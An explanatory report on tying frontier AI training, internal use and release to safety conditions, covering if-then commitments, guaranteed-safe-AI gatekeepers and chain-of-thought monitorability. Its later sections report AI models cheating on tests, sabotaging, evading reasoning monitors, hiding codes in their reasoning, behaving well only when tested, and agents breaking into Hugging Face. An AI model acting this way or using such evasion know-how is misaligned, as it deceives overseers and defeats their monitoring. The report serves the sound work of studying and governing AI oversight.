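# Making Advanced AI Development Conditional on Safety Requirements

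## What it means to make AI capability conditional on safety

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Each generation can do more than the last, and some of the new abilities could help people cause serious harm. Developers used to decide alone when to build a stronger model and who could use it. Published company promises and government laws now tie those decisions to safety, and legislators have drafted stricter laws. These rules centre on the safety condition, a requirement that the developer must meet before it may take a defined step.

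A safety condition has five parts, though the people who write one do not always spell them all out:

- The trigger is the fact that brings the rule into play, such as a test result or an amount of computing power.
- The requirement is what the developer must then do or show.
- The judge is the person or body that decides whether the developer has met the requirement. It may be the chief executive, the board, an outside evaluator, a regulator or a court.
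- The gated step is what the developer may not do in the meantime: start training, use the model inside the company, or release it.
- The consequence of failure is what follows when the developer cannot meet the requirement or ignores it. Often this is only delay.

If a document names no judge, the developer ends up judging itself.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that apply before a developer acts, such as a licence, from measures that punish it afterwards, such as fines, liability or an order to withdraw a model. Safety conditions are the first kind. A law that only makes a company pay for harm already done does not block any step in development, although a fine can be used to enforce a condition.

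### Training, internal use and release

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between these units are called weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images and other data and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular uses, training and testing it repeatedly until satisfied with the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written for governments, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is stored as a set of numbers that someone can copy or steal.

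A gate on training covers the most risks, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. However, regulators have the least information at this stage. Schuett and colleagues point out that abilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so it makes little sense to base a developer's duties before training on the abilities the finished model will have. Regulators therefore often start from computing power. For example, the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to identify general-purpose models that may pose large-scale risks. Computing power is a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk. A rule could also use test results from the previous model or from a partly trained version of the new one.

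The next possible gate is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available for use only within the organisation that built it. Such a system often has fewer safeguards than the public version. Some companies run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and an internal model may be able to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and launch training runs. Internal deployment can also have effects outside the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of the model's development, and that the company reported a mean fourfold productivity gain among its staff. They also warn that a faulty or compromised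 internal model could insert weaknesses into code or poison the training data of its successors.

It is hard to say exactly when internal deployment begins. Kwon and Casper observe that companies can retrain and reconnect internal systems continuously, without a launch date that would be a natural time for a check. The word "deploy" is also ambiguous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, found that most of the uses of the term it examined could extend beyond public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use. The people drafting a rule therefore have to choose what "deploy" covers and when internal deployment begins.

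Release is the easiest step for outsiders to see, since users, journalists and competitors all notice a new product. A safety requirement at release protects the public from misuse of the model, but the developer can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. Kwon and Casper see this as the main weakness of rules that apply only to release, because decisions about internal use determine which products exist later, and how soon.

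### What a requirement can demand

Many safety conditions concern alignment, which Bengio and colleagues define as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. An alignment method is a technique meant to produce that propensity. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. A condition can require developers to apply an alignment method or to test whether it worked. It can also require protections that have little to do with the model's propensities, such as filters on dangerous requests or defences against theft of the weights.

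Regulators in other fields have long had to choose between similar options. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A rule can dictate the technology or steps a firm uses, set the result it must achieve, or tell it how to plan. Their food-safety case illustrates planning. Since 1996 American meat and poultry plants have had to list the hazards at each stage of processing, pick the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. The government does not choose the limits. In AI the three options look like this:

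- A method standard prescribes a technique. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- An outcome standard prescribes a result, for example that skilled attackers must fail to get weapons advice out of the model.
- A process standard prescribes a procedure, such as testing every model for dangerous capabilities before release.

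Schuett and colleagues instead distinguish specific rules from broad principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". This distinction is independent of the previous one, since a process standard can be as specific as a named test protocol or as loose as an instruction to manage risk sensibly. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles last longer but leave more room for argument about whether a developer has complied.

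Most existing AI standards govern process rather than results. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says this of technical standards generally, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites the EU's AI Act as a clear example of regulation through process and standards. This is partly because results are so hard to specify. Coglianese and Crum (2025) note in *Leashes, not guardrails* that a regulator can set a braking test for a car with an AI-assisted brake, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for one uniform test. *Bounding the Black Box* still argues for outcome standards, with public authorities setting numerical tolerances for failure, as aviation did with its 10<sup>-9</sup> standard. It adds that no major jurisdiction has yet done this for AI. Even with a number in place, someone would have to show that a model meets it, and according to Bengio and colleagues, computer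 scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

### If-then commitments

The if-then commitment is the form of safety condition that companies have adopted most widely. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), who directs policy at METR, traces it to work in early 2023 at that nonprofit, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped with that work, wrote the standard introduction in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Karnofsky writes, "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready in time, the developer delays deployment, development or both.

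Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that triggers the condition. A model reaches it when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of the weights. The weights must be secured because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes a model refuse.

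No one can test that threshold directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build weapons. Evaluators instead use easier tasks, such as written questions about biology or laboratory work with harmless substitutes. A model that fails even these is probably far from the threshold, but a pass is less informative. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, with the "then" taking effect when tests show that the dangerous ability is near.

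The appeal was partly political, because people who expected dangerous models soon could sign the same commitment as people who never expected them. If the second group was right, they would have to do little beyond running the tests. Karnofsky also allowed for an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a developer outside the system came close to building something more capable. That adds an exception to the consequence of failure and makes the company's duties depend on what its rivals do.

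The first such policies appeared in late 2023. By mid-2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each published one (Anthropic's included a promise to pause), and sixteen companies had said they would follow. Developers usually make these commitments in a safety framework, a document that sets out their thresholds, protections and decision process. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. That year several developers also reported that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

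The frameworks share a formula but apply it differently. Under the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta would withhold release of a model at its "high" risk level and stop development at "critical". Amazon would withhold public deployment until suitable protections are ready. NVIDIA would send models with the highest risk score to an independent committee for approval, and its framework gives the company's own AI ethics committee as an example. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

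### Evidence and cost

A developer that wants to pass the gate can try to persuade the judge with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. The argument applies only to that use, so a case for letting 50 vetted biologists use a model would not cover selling it to the public. In early 2025 Painter described the safety cases then available as arguments from inability, meaning that the model was safe because it could not yet do the dangerous thing. As models improve, that argument fails, and developers have to rely on evidence about their monitoring, their internal controls and the model's alignment. Such evidence is much harder to produce, and researchers dispute whether safety cases can serve as the basis for a gate at all.

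Developers also give up speed, money or capability to make a model safe, a loss researchers often call the alignment tax. Extra testing delays a launch and, Bengio and colleagues note, can cause a developer to lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Painter reports a conversation about a company of some 30 people that might have had to stop its research and move the whole team onto security to meet the proposed requirements. Karnofsky writes that removing hazardous material from the training data may make a model worse at chemistry and biology in general, and that repeating a training run to remove more of it would be very expensive.

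### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished training a model. Under the developer's safety framework, if a model can guide a science graduate with no laboratory experience through making a dangerous pathogen, the company will not release it until hired attackers have spent 500 hours trying to extract that guidance and failed. The chief executive decides whether they have failed.

In a trial with harmless microbes, novices who use the model do far better than novices who have only a search engine. That result triggers the requirement that the model's safeguards withstand 500 hours of attacks. The company is far from meeting it, because its filter for biology questions is unfinished and attackers get past it in an afternoon. The engineers expect to need until June. The chief executive decides whether the requirement has been met, and failure delays release by three months. Only release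 is conditional, so in the meantime every employee may use the model, and the company may use it to develop a successor.

Small changes to the wording alter what the company may do between March and June:

| Change to the rule | What the company may do before the filter is ready |
|---|---|
| No change | Use the model in-house and train a successor, but not release the model |
| An outside evaluator replaces the chief executive as judge | The same, but management can no longer declare the requirement met on its own reading of the results |
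| The gate covers internal deployment as well as release | Test the model and repair the filter, but not give the model ordinary work |
| The gate covers training of stronger models, and nothing else | Sell the model with its unfinished filter, but not start on a successor |

Having an outside evaluator judge the results instead of the company matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose that in May, after 450 hours, the attackers obtain a set of instructions with one important step missing. Applying the same written requirement, a chief executive with a competitor about to launch might call that a failed attack and release the model in June, while an outside evaluator might call it a success and ask for the filter to be rebuilt.

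The kind of standard matters as much. If the framework had required only a filter, which is a method standard, the company could release the model in March because it already has a filter of sorts. It could also release the model in March under a process standard that required it to commission an attack and record the results, even though those results would show how the attackers got through.

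## The proposal to require a mathematical guarantee of safety

Some researchers want a powerful AI system to be allowed to act only after a computer program has checked a mathematical proof that its behaviour stays within agreed limits. This is a much stricter condition than passing a test by hired attackers. If they spend 500 hours on a model and fail, the developer learns only that those attackers could not break it in that time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. They want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is safe if it is above some threshold of risk or capability, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

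Supporters of the proposal first point to the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results may also stop holding when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well only during the test.

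### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, has three components besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a program that works out how far the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

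Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a controller never orders more than 80 megawatts of power. It can't check whether 80 megawatts will cause a blackout, because that depends on the grid. The model also has to represent uncertainty. Some events have known probabilities. Where nobody can give a credible figure, the model can list a range of possible behaviours for the verifier to check in full. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate.

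The AI system is a policy π, which chooses actions based on what it has observed so far, and the world model is m. The specification φ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m). The verifier computes or estimates φ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. If φ gives the probability of a blackout in the next day, the permitted range might be 0 to 0.0001. The guarantee applies to the pair, so the verifier has to start again when someone corrects the world model.

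Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none, only assumptions buried in the training data. 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones. 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics. 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
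| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 0: none. 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: plain-language rules that an opaque AI model interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties. 4: formal rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts. 5: AI-written rules whose parts people have audited | 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties. 7: everything people might want, in every context |
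| Verifier (0 to 10) | 0: none. 1: ad hoc tests. 2: a standard set of tests | 3 to 7: increasingly thorough automated searches for failures | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has missed. 9: a reliable upper bound on the chance of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Only a verifier at level 8 or above gives a strong guarantee. Today's safety frameworks use written tests and hired attackers, which belong near the bottom of that scale. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. However, a high grade on one scale cannot make up for a low grade on another, so a level 10 proof that relies on a simulator no one can inspect shows only that the system is safe in the simulator.

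### How a gatekeeper admits or refuses an action

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a British research programme, calls the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change. Representatives of those affected decide how much risk is acceptable. Another AI model then searches for a proof. A proof checker, a program simple enough for people to verify by hand, accepts or rejects the proof.

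The proof can cover a complete AI system before anyone deploys it. If that is too difficult, the gatekeeper can check actions one by one while the system runs:

1. The AI system proposes an action.
2. The verifier tries to certify that, after this action, a simple backup controller would still very probably be able to return everything to a safe state.
3. If the verifier succeeds, the action goes ahead.
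4. If it fails or runs out of time, the backup controller takes over. The previous certificate already covers its ability to recover.

The backup controller need not do the job well. It only has to be safe.

Suppose a wind farm and a bank of batteries share a power line to a city. If the line carries more than 400 megawatts, it shuts down and the city's hospital loses power. Every five minutes, an AI system decides how much power the batteries should send. A backup controller can only cut the batteries' output to zero.

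Dalrymple's own example of a specification requires the probability to stay below 1 in 10,000 that people come to harm under the AI controller who would not have if it had done nothing. A similar rule for the batteries could require that, on any day, the chance of a blackout that would not have happened with the batteries idle stay below 1 in 10,000. The system makes 288 decisions a day, so dividing this allowance equally gives about 3.5 in 10 million per decision.

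At six in the evening, the wind farm is sending 310 megawatts and the AI system proposes to add 80 from the batteries. The line would then overload if the wind farm's output rose by more than 10 megawatts in the next five minutes. The world model puts the chance of that at 1 in 50, so the gatekeeper rejects the order and the backup controller cuts the batteries to zero. If the AI system had proposed 50 megawatts, the line would have overloaded only if the wind farm's output rose by more than 40. The world model puts the chance of that at no more than 3 in 10 million, so the gatekeeper would have approved the order. Over a full day of decisions, that level of risk adds up to about 0.9 in 10,000, just inside the limit.

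This would be a level 9 verifier with, at best, a level 3 world model and a level 3 specification. The guarantee covers every wind pattern in the model, including patterns that no test has tried, but several things lie outside it:

- The world model may be wrong. The line might fail at 380 megawatts on a hot day, or residents might have installed solar panels that the model omits.
- The specification may leave out something that matters. A blackout that the batteries could have prevented does not count, because it would also have happened with the batteries idle. A controller that did nothing while the city went dark would pass.
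- Someone may tamper with the equipment. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of modelling errors in a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proven to meet its specification will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. If the battery model is wrong once in a million decisions, this adds a risk of up to 2.9 in 10,000 over one day, about three times the limit in the specification, and up to 10 percent over a year. To keep the yearly figure at 1 in 10,000, the model could be wrong only about once in a billion decisions, and one battery site would take about 9,500 years to make that many. These are worst cases, since most modelling errors would not cause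 a blackout. The engineers would still have to justify ε with evidence from outside the proof, largely tests and operating records.

### When the model or the specification is wrong

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that even a perfect proof may have no useful bearing on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a good world model includes its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This answer is sound, but allowing for more uncertainty can make the system less useful. If the battery model allowed for every imaginable gust, the gatekeeper would keep the batteries idle all day.

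They also argue that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to escape human control would need one to carry out complicated plans reliably. This argument is less convincing, because an AI system with a harmful plan has to predict only what is relevant to that plan, whereas the gatekeeper's model has to cover every route to harm. The system's knowledge might also exist only in its weights, in a form that no auditor can read.

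A better answer is that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A regulator could look up the 3 in 10 million chance of a sudden gust and dispute it, which few test reports allow.

The specification is the harder problem for general-purpose models. Engineers routinely write formal specifications for robots that must avoid collisions or controllers that must keep a machine within a safe range, but nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. It could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. A measurable substitute, such as complaints from users,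 is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target. A more capable system will be better at finding harmful behaviour that draws no complaints.

An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being and a different event would have led to a better outcome. What counts as harm therefore depends on the chosen default, much as the battery rule depended on comparing the controller with idle batteries. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

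They reply that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what an AI system should aim for. That is true of training, but a training objective can be rough and still be useful, whereas any gap in a proof's specification is also a gap in what it guarantees. Their case is stronger for narrow guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips with a provable off switch. They also recommend monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is wrong, and letting its permission to operate expire unless the verifier approves it again. A law that required a proof for every powerful AI system might allow the battery controller, but for now it would effectively ban the general-purpose models that frontier developers sell.

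### What ARIA set out to build

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds, has backed the idea with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. Under the founding plan, one group of teams would build a common language for world models and specifications, and software to check proofs. A single institution would train AI models to write the world models, search for proofs and produce controllers that a verifier could check. Other teams would apply the results. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, in which the new system outperformed existing operations and withstood disruption better.

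This came from a plan for a worldwide safety condition. Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most capable AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the world had defences against rogue AI. In the plan's simplified game-theoretic model, they would have reason to keep such an agreement if it lasted less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

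ARIA released the money in stages. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interfaces. Nine teams across the country began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had set aside another £18 million for the machine-learning work, but cancelled it in late 2025, shortly before the deadline to apply. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the money into tools.

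ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for physical applications such as grids. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says the plan changed because the programme had counted on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and this proved wrong. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. The new plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

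Its results up to late 2026 are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least seven of the theory projects had closed by September, while others were still working on the mathematics of the common language. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain, built mathematical models of its processes and is now developing tools with industrial partners. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million and are trying to prove properties of production software, including code on millions of Android devices and systems that contain AI agents. No project has yet produced the demonstration described in the founding plan, in which an organisation would rely on a gatekeeper in its everyday operations.

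### What AI-written proofs change

Formal verification, the practice of proving that a system meets its specification, used to be too expensive for most purposes. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify.

AI is quickly lowering that cost. The call cites a 2025 benchmark that gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean, three languages for writing code that a computer can verify. By late 2026 AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, so these rates probably understate what current models can do. Nobody needs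 to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the checker rejects any faulty step. Proofs are also harder to cheat on than ordinary software tests, because a program can pass a test by handling only the cases in it, while a proof has to cover every possible case.

These successes concern proving, however, and the specifications already existed. The famous problems of mathematics also come with specifications, since mathematicians agree on what a conjecture states, and its truth does not depend on physical conditions. The people who build a gatekeeper have to write the specification themselves, and their world model has to match reality. If the power line fails at 380 megawatts and the model puts the limit at 400, the guarantee can be wrong however good the prover is.

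Software is an easier case, because the programming language and the processor's instructions settle most of what a program will do. But ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may omit real attacks, and that components that the proof relies on may fail. ARIA's call therefore sets out eight-week cycles in which teams build and verify a system for six weeks, independent attackers try to break it for one, and everyone reviews the results in the last. Guaranteed safe AI was meant to improve on testing, but here testing is still used to find what the proof left out. Other defences are also needed, since ARIA estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of cyberattack costs come from attacks that involve no phishing, social engineering or compromised suppliers.

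Faster proofs help with specifications indirectly. When a proof takes an hour instead of a year, engineers can try out a specification, see what it permits and revise it. AI models can propose specifications and look for cases where two versions differ. Such a search might well have found the battery controller that does nothing during a blackout, though people would still have to decide whether that behavior was acceptable.

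Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme is funding tools that help people audit both. The AI's trustworthiness matters much more in writing specifications than in proving, because a proof checker can catch a faulty proof but not a specification that is too weak. Ammann lists as open questions how much of the work AI can safely take on and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

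## Requiring readable reasoning and a written constitution in training

No developer can yet prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so any technique that a rule required for today's models would have to be one that developers already use. One obvious candidate is keeping a model's written reasoning readable and informative, so that overseers can search it for signs of bad intent. Another is training the model to follow a published document that describes how it should behave.

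### Why written reasoning is informative

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question or take an action. This text, called the chain of thought (CoT), is often surprisingly frank. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues noted that models about to cheat or tamper with data have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". A second AI model can read the text and block the action or alert a person. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them had it been running.

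Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning tends to reveal what it is doing. First, a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and the model can carry a result back to the bottom only by writing it down. Second, models learned to write from human language, and they often spell out their reasoning from habit, even on tasks they could do without it. Overseers can rely more on the first reason, because further training might remove the habit.

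*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that these explanations can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Korbak and colleagues accept that the text is incomplete, and claim only that a monitor can catch some misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. So suspicious reasoning is a good reason to stop an action, but harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model is safe.

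### What makes it less informative

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and the training process strengthens whatever led to a good result. If the reward depends only on the result, the model gets no extra reward for disguising its reasoning.

That changes when the developer grades the reasoning itself. Suppose a developer deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating on a programming test. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and cheating may earn more points. Rewarding brevity also damages the reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. An AI judge scored how readable and complete its reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. Over 200 training steps, the average score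 on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

Training the answers to look good may also indirectly make the reasoning look good, because the same weights produce both. Even without pressure to look good, the reasoning may drift away from ordinary English during long training on results alone, since nothing rewards the model for staying readable.

A new architecture could remove much of a model's need to write out its reasoning. In simplified terms, a model with 100 layers can carry out about 100 steps in a row before it has to write anything down. If the developer loops the signal through the same layers ten times, the model can carry out about 1,000. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls the length of the longest such unwritten computation a model's opaque serial depth, and calculates upper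 limits on it for Google's Gemma models.

Developers also make mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic unintentionally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes. This was at least the company's second such incident.

### What developers have promised

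Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning. They also wanted developers to publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and to consider those results when deciding what to train and release. If a model's reasoning became opaque during training, for example, the developer might go back to an earlier version.

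They thought a developer might reasonably grade the reasoning if doing so made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, and they did not ask for a ban on the practice. They warned that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods.

The commitments since then vary in strength. In March 2026 OpenAI described an "ongoing commitment" not to apply training pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends only that developers, "all else equal", prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice" (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). Google DeepMind has said it may give outside assessors access to raw reasoning when a particular safety question requires it. Anthropic publishes several measures of monitorability, but its Responsible Scaling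 Policy contains no promise about how it trains the reasoning text.

### How they measure it

Davies and Bearman, whose report comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions. If one fails, the later ones are of little use. They propose that developers report on each:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model needs its reasoning text for complex work | Qualified outsiders read the raw text and check relevant facts about the architecture |
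| People can read the text | An AI grader, calibrated against human ratings, scores it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| The text reflects the actual computation | Testers plant a cue that changes the answer and see whether the text mentions it, alter the text to see whether the answer changes, and reword it to see whether performance drops |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Testers measure the share of harmful actions that get past it |
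| Reading the text helps | Testers compare a monitor that sees only actions with one that also sees the reasoning |

The rewording test checks for hidden codes. If a paraphrase with the same meaning makes the model perform worse, the exact words carried information that a human reader would miss.

Davies and Bearman found that, as of mid-October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all fully reported the last item but only partly reported the other four. The companies also use different tests, so outsiders cannot tell whose models are easiest to monitor. Some shared tools exist. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that lets any capable language model grade reasoning for legibility and coverage (whether the reasoning includes the steps that led to the answer). Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*,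 released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its main score. That score multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that, in the company's own tests, the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade monitoring under adversarial conditions. Its score for controlling its own reasoning text on request rose from 16.1 to 60.9 percent, according to Forkast, a news site. OpenAI released the model despite these results. Press reports also describe a looped architecture, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed.

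OpenAI's promise to keep its graders away from the reasoning text addresses only one reason that models become harder to monitor. A company could do the same and still build a model whose reasoning text reveals less because the model relies on it less. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would partly address this by having companies regularly report externally verified information about how much reasoning their architectures allow without text.

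### Training to a published document

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a constitution, a public document that describes the character and priorities it wants them to have. In Anthropic's original 2022 technique, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and reinforcement learning rewards answers of the preferred kind.

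OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, first appeared in 2024 and is closer to a rulebook. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then the user's, and it works through sample conversations. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives reasons at greater length and leaves more to the model's judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. An inspector could check a model against the Model Spec more easily, since more of its provisions have a definite right answer.

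Neither document is much use as a safety condition unless someone checks that training follows it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI models search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders (human or AI), and training processes or data that are "out of line with the public Constitution". This is a company goal, and no step in development is conditional on meeting it.

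The policy leaves the procedure open, but a check could run like this:

1. The company logs every change to a training run, including new data, new instructions for the AI models that grade answers, and the person or AI agent responsible.
2. An AI reviewer compares each change with the constitution. If an engineer tells the grader to favour answers that agree with the user, the reviewer flags a conflict with the passages on honesty.
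3. Someone outside the engineer's team investigates and can stop the run.
4. The company reports serious findings to an outside reviewer.

False alarms would be one practical problem. If a company logged 200,000 changes a month and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, people would have to check 2,000 false alarms. They might start to approve flagged changes without reading them closely.

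The check could also miss serious problems. In the Mythos Preview incident, a reviewer looking for conflicts with the constitution might have overlooked a log entry showing that the training signal had access to the reasoning text, because the data and grading instructions could have looked fine. A simple automated test of what each grader receives would be better suited to catching that error. Training can also go wrong when every input is acceptable. A reward for passing software tests fits any sensible constitution, but a model may learn from it to cheat on the tests. The company has to examine the finished model to find that out, and Anthropic plans separate alignment assessments to do this.

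The reviewer may be unreliable. If it comes from the same family as the model in training, it might share the fault it is supposed to detect. The company also writes the constitution, so if the training conflicts with it, the company could change the constitution instead of the training.

A rule that required both methods would need to specify how they interact. Grading a model's reasoning against its constitution is the obvious way to align the two, but it could teach the model to leave unwelcome thoughts out of its written reasoning.

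### Whether a rule should name a method

A regulator could turn either practice into a method standard. One rule might forbid developers from rewarding or penalising reasoning text, and another might require them to train every frontier model on a published constitution. An inspector with access to the training code and records can check compliance with both, and the rules apply before there is a finished model to test. They also don't need a pass mark. Korbak and colleagues consider it unclear what level of monitorability would be enough for safety, which makes an outcome standard hard to write.

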